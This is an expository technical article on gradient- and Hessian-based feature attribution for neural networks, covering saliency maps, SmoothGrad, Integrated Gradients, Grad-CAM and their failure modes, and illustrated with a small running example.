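# Feature Attribution and Hessian-Based Explanations of Neural Networks, and How They Fail

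## Derivatives, attributions and what it means to explain a prediction

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input a number, called its attribution, that represents its share in the output or its effect on it. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a medical record. For images, software usually draws the attributions as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they analyze a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree. Related methods score a model's internal components, its weights, or the examples in its training data.

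People want such methods because neural networks compute their outputs from huge numbers of learned weights, which makes their predictions hard to understand. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. High accuracy on similar photographs would not reveal this reliance on the background, but a saliency map that is brightest on the snow might.

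Some attribution methods use the network's first derivatives, some remove features and rerun the network, and some use its second derivatives, which form a matrix called the Hessian.

### The network as a function

A trained network is a function $f(x; \theta)$. The input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is a list of $d$ features, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights that training has set. In a classifier, $f$ usually means the logit of one class, the score that the network gives the class before it turns its scores into probabilities. Inside, the network alternates between linear steps and a simple nonlinear function $\phi$:

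$$f(x) = W_m\,\phi(W_{m-1}\,\phi(\dots\phi(W_1 x + b_1)\dots) + b_{m-1}) + b_m.$$

The matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ together make up $\theta$. To explain a single prediction, one normally holds $\theta$ fixed and varies $x$.

The gradient of $f$ with respect to the input is the vector of partial derivatives, $\nabla_x f = (\partial f/\partial x_1, \dots, \partial f/\partial x_d)$. If the entry for a feature is 3, raising that feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The input Hessian is the $d \times d$ matrix with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$, which measure how fast the partial derivative for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. Diagonal entries measure how the function bends along one feature, while off-diagonal entries measure interaction, the extent to which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

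The second-order Taylor expansion puts the two together to predict the output after a small step $\delta$ away from $x$:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla_x f^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta.$$

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ has output 1 and gradient $(1, 1)$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. For a step back to $(0, 0)$, the first-order Taylor expansion gives $1 - 2 = -1$. Adding the Hessian term, which is 1, gives the correct value of 0. The second-order expansion is exact here because the function is quadratic, but for a network it is an approximation that is good only near the expansion point $x$.

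Derivatives can also be taken with respect to the network's weights, $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower a loss, which measures the network's error on the training data. The loss Hessian contains the second derivatives of that loss with respect to $\theta$. It is hard to work with in practice because of its size, as a network with a million weights has a loss Hessian with a trillion entries. The gradient of the loss is zero at a minimum $\theta^*$, so the second-order approximation near that point is $L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \frac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^{\top} H (\theta - \theta^*)$, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto show. A small change to the weights in a direction of high curvature greatly increases the loss.

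### Piecewise linear networks and a running example

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, for $\phi$. It computes $\max(0, z)$, so it lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose one fixes which units are on (positive) and which are off. Each ReLU then amounts to multiplication by 1 or by 0, and a network with one hidden layer becomes

$$f(x) = W_2\,S\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

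where $S$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. Nothing nonlinear is left. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) derives the same result for any number of layers. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a flat-sided region, and within it the network is a linear function plus a constant.

Such a function is called piecewise linear. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear function and no others. The function can have very many linear pieces, or regions. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) give an upper bound of $2^N$ regions for $N$ hidden units, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred units.

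This geometry matters for explanations based on derivatives. Inside a region, the gradient is constant and the input Hessian of the logit is zero. The function bends only at the boundaries, where the second derivatives do not exist. A Taylor expansion is therefore exact within the region but may be badly wrong just outside it. The loss Hessian does not vanish in the same way, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another and the usual loss functions are themselves curved.

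A very small network shows the consequence. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2),$$

with the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. A baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that stands for the absence of features. This function is a ReLU network with a single hidden unit, since $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network of this kind to criticise gradient-based scores.

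At $(1, 1)$ the hidden unit receives $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ and is off. A small change to either feature leaves it off, so the output stays at 1 and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. Yet the two features together have raised the output from 0 at the baseline to its maximum of 1. In this condition, called saturation, the output has stopped changing and the gradient is near zero even though the features matter.

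### Four meanings of "importance"

That calculation is correct, but the gradient may not be what the person reading the heat map wanted to know. Wang and colleagues point out that the task is underdetermined, because there are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, and "importance" has no rigorous definition that would supply the missing constraints. Each method therefore defines importance in its own way, usually as the answer to one of four questions.

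The gradient gives the exact rate at which a model's output responds to a tiny change in the input. This sensitivity at one point can be quite different from a feature's effect on the prediction. In a linear model $f(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, the gradient is $w$ for every input, whether a given feature is at an extreme value or at zero. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a regression experiment in which plain gradients gave scores close to one throughout to the three features with linear effects. The gradients therefore failed to recover each feature's contribution to a particular prediction.

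Attributions relative to a baseline $x'$ explain the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ between the model's output at the input $x$ and its output at the baseline. Many methods require the attributions to sum to this difference, a property called completeness. In a linear model, the natural share of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so even a feature with a large weight gets zero attribution if it equals its baseline value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls these scores global attributions and sensitivity scores local. These labels are confusing because other authors use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction.

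The baseline helps define what an attribution explains, so changing it can change the attribution even when the model and prediction stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the two features receive equal credit. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, $x_2$ receives all the credit because it is the only feature that differs from the baseline.

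A single gradient cannot, in general, determine how much each feature contributed to a prediction, because the path from the baseline to the input may cross many linear regions. Methods that assign credit instead add up gradients along a path, propagate differences from the baseline back through the layers, or average over many combinations of present and absent features.

An ablation tests what happens when a feature is removed. Researchers replace the feature, run the network again and record the change in the output. In images, the replacement may be a grey square. The effects of removing each feature separately need not add up to the effect of removing them all. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two separate effects add up to 2, although setting both to zero also reduces the output by only 1. Both effects are real,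 but attributions that satisfy completeness must add up to 1 here, so they cannot report both in full.

Removal also has drawbacks that a derivative avoids. Testing $d$ features one at a time takes at least $d$ further runs of the network, whereas a gradient takes one backward pass. The network also needs a value for every input, so a removed feature has to be replaced with something. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data, the altered input $(1, 0)$ is off-manifold, meaning it is unlike anything the network was trained on. Wang and colleagues note that when the prediction drops, it is hard to say how much of the drop is due to losing the feature and how much is due to the strangeness of the altered input.

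The most direct way to find which training data produced a behaviour is to delete a training example, retrain the network and compare its output on the input of interest. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe this leave-one-out procedure in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its main drawback, they note, is that every example tested requires a complete retraining. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They combine the gradient of the loss on the deleted example with the inverse of the loss Hessian to estimate how far the weights would shift. For a given gradient, the estimated shift is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. For the wolf classifier, a saliency map might highlight the snow, while a search of the training data might find the photographs of wolves in snow from which the network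 learned to use it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores for features, training examples and internal components all rely on perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. This describes the methods fairly, but the scores are not interchangeable. For a neuron, too, the effect of slightly changing its activation can differ from the effect of removing it.

### What the model relies on and what is informative in the world

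An explanation can also be ambiguous about whether it describes the model or the data. The two can differ because a model may ignore a feature that is informative about the label, or rely on one that has no real connection with the outcome.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrated the difference with a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They trained it on health-survey records of 25,535 people and computed two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The interventional version fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, and it gave body mass index a score of zero. The observational version fills them in based on what the known features imply, and it gave body mass index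 some of the credit because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues think that either answer can be right, depending on the use, and they give an example of each. In the first, they trained a model of loan defaults and set hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, since changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change its prediction. In the second, they took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a form of regression that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped but that were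 correlated with those it kept.

The loan experiment measured success by the model's own predictions, which suits a score built to track the model. It did not test whether applicants who actually changed that feature would be more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions can answer this causal question only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies seldom state. In the gene experiment, changing the model was also a remedy, because a regression with a different penalty, the elastic net, spread its weight across correlated genes by itself. An audit of a network aims to explain the model, so a score that credits features the network doesn't use will mislead the auditor, except perhaps one looking for stand-ins for a protected attribute.

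### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation of a model is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that people find it reasonable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two, using the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. A convincing explanation that is wrong about the model leaves the judge worse off than one that looks like nonsense.

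Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot be evidence of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the network's reasoning would not need the explanation. They also reject the argument that an explanation is faithful if it helps people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

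Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the true attributions of a large network to compare against. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results vary across tasks and models. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, assume that there is one truly faithful attribution, and infer from the wide disagreement between methods that some of them must be unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey reject that assumption and hold that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Their position is the stronger one when the methods define importance differently. In the running example, $(0, 0)$ is faithful as a report of sensitivity but useless as a division of credit. If two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, however, a disagreement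 means that at least one of them is wrong.

Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input, the random seed or a setting of the method changes slightly. One formal version, Lipschitz stability, requires a constant $L$ such that the attributions for any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the appeal of such conditions to the assumption that when a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, its reasoning is also similar. Under this assumption, explanations that differ sharply between such inputs must be unfaithful.

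The running example violates that assumption. The gradient is $(1, 1)$ below the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $(0, 0)$ above it, so two inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close, with nearly equal outputs, and still have quite different gradients. No constant $L$ can satisfy the assumption, yet the jump is a real property of the function. A heat map that never changed would pass every stability test but explain nothing. Instability is a good reason to distrust an attribution as a summary of how the model behaves around an input, but it does not prove that the attribution is wrong at that input.

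Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail in some cases, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use, rather than label the method faithful or unfaithful.

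## Gradients, smoothed gradients and Integrated Gradients

The most direct way to explain a prediction with derivatives is to compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input and draw it as a heat map. These maps look noisy for photographs, and their scores vanish where the network saturates. Most later gradient methods try to fix one of these two problems.

### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for a convolutional network, a type of image model that slides small filters across the picture. The method takes a trained network, an image $x$ and a class $c$. Its starting point is a linear score $f_c(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, in which the magnitude of $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters to the class. For a deep network, the entries of the gradient at the given image take the place of these weights,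 as in the first-order Taylor expansion. Since a colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, Simonyan and colleagues gave each pixel the largest of its three derivatives in absolute value:

$$M_i(x) = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\right|.$$

The map shows which pixels would change the class score most if altered very slightly. For the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the input $(1, 1)$, the gradient is $(0, 0)$, as found earlier.

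Taking the absolute value of the gradient hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that it nonetheless gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggest that the sign depends on context in these photographs. For example, a ball has a negative gradient if it is dark on a bright background and a positive one if it is white on a dark background. The sign is more useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

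Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the most influence on the class score to lie on the object, and they tested this by entering an ImageNet contest for drawing boxes around objects. Their network was trained only on class labels. With five guesses allowed per image, it had an error of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which was trained on object positions. Gradients therefore carry considerable information about location, but the result was partly due to a further step. Because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, a segmentation program spread the highlighted area over neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Finding the object also doesn't show that the map is faithful, since a faithful map for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would highlight the snow instead of the wolf.

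### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually contain many bright specks that seem unrelated to anything in the picture. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, or the derivatives might fluctuate so sharply with tiny changes in the input that their values at any one point mean little.

To look into the second possibility, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed greatly. This is unsurprising in a ReLU network, where even a short path can cross many linear regions.

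SmoothGrad takes the same inputs as gradient saliency plus a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of samples $n$. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

SmoothGrad's average gradient estimates how sensitive the output is across a neighbourhood of the input. Averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, so it also estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, $\mathbb{E}[f_c(x + \varepsilon)]$, where $\sigma$ sets the amount of smoothing.

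In the running example, suppose SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature. The gradient is $(1, 1)$ at noisy points where $x_1 + x_2$ is below 1 and $(0, 0)$ elsewhere, so each feature's score is the probability that the noisy sum is below 1. The noisy sum has mean 2 and standard deviation $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, so 1 is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, and each feature's score is about 0.079.

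The result is no longer zero, but its size depends on the noise. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a score indistinguishable from zero, and a standard deviation of 2 gives about 0.36. These scores measure how close the input is to a region where the features still have an effect, and are not shares of the output.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. After inspecting 200 random images, they judged the smoothed maps more visually coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. This is evidence only that the maps look plausible, and they say they had no ground truth for a quantitative comparison. They also say the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures differently from others.

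The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples, and estimates that almost every map contains some speckle of this kind, in a proportion of up to 12.62 per cent. If both features in the running example had to lie between 0 and 1, about 77 per cent of the noisy points around $(1, 1)$ would be invalid inputs.

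### Gradient times input

Smoothing leaves the question the same: it is still about sensitivity. Someone interested in contributions can start from the share $w_i x_i$ that feature $i$ has in a linear model when the baseline is zero. The analogous score for a network is

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient times input estimates how much the output would fall if feature $i$ were set to zero, assuming the function is linear between the feature's current value and zero. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ it gives 2, but the output falls by only 1. In the running example it gives $(0, 0)$ again, because saturation makes both gradients zero and multiplying them by inputs of 1 leaves them at zero.

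Multiplying by the image makes the maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. A pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, so if 0 stands for black, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

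The choice of 0 for black is a convention, and changing it changes the scores from gradient times input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks on handwritten digits that gave identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from $-1$ to 0. Plain gradients produced the same map for both networks, while gradient times input produced different ones. In the running example, the gradient at $(0.4, 0.4)$ is $(1, 1)$, so each feature scores 0.4. If we subtract 1 from both features and adjust the network to compensate, the same input becomes $(-0.6, -0.6)$ and each feature scores $-0.6$. Both features now seem to oppose the output instead of supporting it, though the model's behaviour has not changed.

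### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, collects the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the input. It needs a network, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, and it uses the straight line $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attribution of feature $i$ is

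$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average derivative for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. The score therefore measures how much of the change in output from $x'$ to $x$ came from feature $i$ when all features move together at constant speed.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the line, so that $g(0) = f(x')$ and $g(1) = f(x)$. By the chain rule,

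$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns each term on the right into $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$. The theorem says that the left side integrates to $g(1) - g(0)$. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The theorem still holds when the line crosses the kinks of a ReLU network at isolated points, because it holds on each piece between kinks and the network's output is continuous. A line that runs along a kink is a harder case because the partial derivatives may not exist there.

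In the running example, the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient is $(1, 1)$ until $\alpha = 0.5$ and $(0, 0)$ afterwards, so its average is 0.5 for each feature. Each feature changes by 1, so each receives an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, the full difference in output. Integrated Gradients handles saturation here because it includes the part of the line where the output is still rising.

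Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5 per cent, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness can be used to check the result. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in output, the sum needs more steps. The total in the running example should be 1. With 5 steps each feature gets 0.4, a total of 0.8, and with 25 steps each gets 0.48, a total of 0.96. The check tests only the total, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would also pass.

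In the original paper, Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find a real fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. They noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions despite having different neighbours. They then found that the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute equally. This is stronger evidence for the method than a convincing heat map because the attributions led to a claim they could confirm from the network's design. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer required, they also found that the word "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer, which looks like an accident of the training data.

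### What the baseline and the path decide

The following table gives the Integrated Gradients attributions in the running example for four baselines, with the input always at $(1, 1)$.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $(0.5, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $(0, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

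Every row satisfies completeness. With the baseline $(1, 0)$ the output is already at its maximum, so there is no difference to share out.

For images, the usual baseline is entirely black. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no attribution however strongly the network depends on them. The black ball is therefore still missing from the map, as it was under gradient times input. A white baseline would let the ball receive attribution, but the white background would get none. Any single-colour baseline has the same problem with pixels of its own colour. Defining the baseline by what it depicts, rather than by fixed input values, does remove the dependence on encoding. In the digit experiment, Integrated Gradients gave different maps for the two networks when the baseline was the number zero, but the same map when it was a black image.

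Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output. The first two rows of the table show that this leaves a lot of freedom. Sundararajan and colleagues also say the baseline should contain no signal of its own. An image of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change might score zero for "elephant", but the attributions would then partly reflect the microscope. An image of random noise meets the requirement as well as a black one does, and they prefer black partly for appearance, because it can show edges more cleanly. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, with a vector of zeros. No real word has that embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero a natural limit.

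Attributions can also be averaged over many baselines, as Expected Gradients does with inputs drawn from the training data. In the running example, an equal mixture of $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ gives each feature 0.25. These sum to 0.5, which is the output at the input minus the average output at the baselines. No single colour is a blind spot any longer, but the attributions now describe how this input differs from a typical one, so they depend on which inputs count as typical.

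The scores also depend on the choice of path. If $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ does, the output reaches its maximum during the first leg, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The opposite order reverses the scores. Completeness holds for both orders, because the derivation above works for any smooth path and for any chain of straight legs. Averaging the two orders gives 0.5 each, as the straight line does, but the two methods don't agree for every function. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, the straight line attributes the whole output to $x_1$, which is the smaller feature throughout, while averaging the two orders attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective.

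They argued for the straight line because it is the simplest path and the only one that always gives equal scores to features with identical roles and values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves replacements. One of these shows that Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets four conditions: completeness, linearity, zero credit for features the function ignores, and symmetric monotonicity. This result justifies the straight line only for users who have reason to require all four.

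Researchers have since proposed paths that adapt to the model, paths that gradually remove blur from an image, and paths defined by a generative model. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist that includes reporting such choices alongside the heat map. This is sensible, since the scores in the table mean little without the first column. To justify a baseline as well as report it, a study has to say which comparison the reader of the map wants to make.

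### Grad-CAM

Deng and colleagues put gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and a further method called Grad-CAM under one formula,

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right](x_i - b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the baseline value. The methods differ in the baseline and in what they average the gradient over. Gradient times input uses zero and does not average, while Integrated Gradients averages along a line. Grad-CAM averages over positions in the image, and it applies the formula to a layer inside the network instead of to the pixels.

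A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one, written $A^k$, records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between recognisable content, such as parts of objects, and information about position. The method first gives each feature map a weight for class $c$ by averaging the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions in the grid:

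$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The resulting map shows where in the image the network detected patterns that, on the whole, raise the score for class $c$. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because the positions where they occur probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen object. The running example has no convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it.

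For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for the class "boxer". It also locates objects better than gradient saliency does. On VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5 per cent for the network's first guess, against 61.1 per cent for boxes drawn from gradient saliency. These figures measure agreement with the object's position, not with what the network used.

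The method produces a coarse map. In VGG-16 the map has only 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the whole image. It can show that the network responded to the cat without showing whether the stripes or the ears mattered. Averaging the gradient over positions can also lose information. If a pattern raises the score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its average gradient is zero and its feature map contributes nothing to the result, although the network depends on the pattern in both places.

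### Adding the same function to every logit

All these methods usually differentiate a logit. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to the logit of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged for every input. In this formula, the numerator and every term of the denominator gain the same factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. However, the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_c$ to $\nabla f_c + \nabla g$. Since $g$ is arbitrary, the new gradient can be anything.

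Suppose the running example is the logit of the first of two classes, and the second logit is always zero. Adding $g(x) = 5x_1 - 3x_2$ to both logits does not change the classifier's predictions. However, the gradient of the first logit at $(1, 1)$ changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(5, -3)$. Integrated Gradients changes from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(5.5, -2.5)$, because it adds the attributions for $g$ to the original ones. Completeness still holds, since the attributions now sum to 3, the new value of the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used the same trick to distort the Grad-CAM maps of an image classifier without changing its outputs.

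One remedy is to explain a quantity in which $g$ cancels. The gradient of the usual training loss for class $c$, which is $-\log p_c$, equals

$$-\nabla f_c + \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j.$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient contributes $-\nabla g$ to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, $+\nabla g$ to the second, so the contributions cancel. The gradient of $p_c$ is also unaffected by $g$. However, both gradients reintroduce saturation, because the two terms cancel as $p_c$ approaches 1. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that for very confident predictions the remaining gradient may be mostly noise. The gradient of the difference between two logits, $f_c - f_j$, is also independent of $g$ and does not shrink merely because the network is confident, but the user must choose which other class to compare with.

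The choice of output also affects results in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that Grad-CAM-type methods did better when explaining probabilities, methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, and results for plain gradients varied. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when generating images to typify a class, because a class's probability can rise simply when other classes' scores fall. But someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over the others may consider those lower scores part of the answer.

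It is puzzling that the logit gradients of trained networks tend to highlight objects if those gradients could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. One can read $e^{f_c(x)}$, up to a constant factor, as the probability density of images in class $c$. The logit gradient then points towards images that are more typical of the class under this model, and it would highlight objects to the extent that the implicit density resembles the true one.

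They tested the idea by training four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was an ordinary network. The second had a penalty, called score matching, that pulled the implicit density towards the data, and the third had a penalty that pushed it away. The fourth had a penalty on large gradients. To judge the maps, they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average value and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least for the networks with score matching and the gradient penalty, and most for the one whose density was pushed away from the data, as the hypothesis predicts.

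The gradient penalty worked well even though it was not designed to model the data, so a simpler explanation may be that smoother functions have more useful gradients. The maps improved, but accuracy fell from 78.0 per cent to 72.2 per cent with score matching and to 76.6 per cent with the gradient penalty.

In a second test, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs. The result was more troubling, because gradients from the two best networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. The other networks' gradients could not have depended on anything peculiar to the ordinary network, so their success must come from what the networks and the data have in common.

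Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all, but their proof shows only that a classifier's predictions do not determine its logit gradients. A logit map can therefore contain structure that has no bearing on any prediction. The proof does not show that ordinary training adds harmful amounts of such structure. The loss gradient is not completely reliable either. As they also note, a tiny ripple of very high frequency would barely change the loss but could change its gradient enormously.

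### Feature leakage

Gradients can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the logits. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient magnitude and made two datasets, one keeping only the top-ranked pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked ones. They then trained new networks on each dataset and compared their accuracy. If the assumption holds, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

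For a simple network on photographs of house numbers, the top-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy than the bottom-ranked ones, as the assumption predicts. On pictures of clothing, the ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For deeper networks on two sets of natural images, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy when Shah and colleagues kept fewer than 40 per cent of the pixels. However, the test trains a new network, so it shows what information the pixels contain, which may differ from what the original network used.

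To close the gap, they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it gives no information about the class. Each block is equally likely to be on top. Networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the null block left their predictions unchanged on almost every image, so the predictions depended almost entirely on the digit.

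The gradients of ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues proposed that the network's gradient for one image also marks places where the signal appears in other images, which they called feature leakage. They tested this explanation on a second dataset that was the same except that the digit was always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted the digit but not the null block. The comparison is well controlled because the null block looked the same in both datasets, and the only change was whether a digit could appear there.

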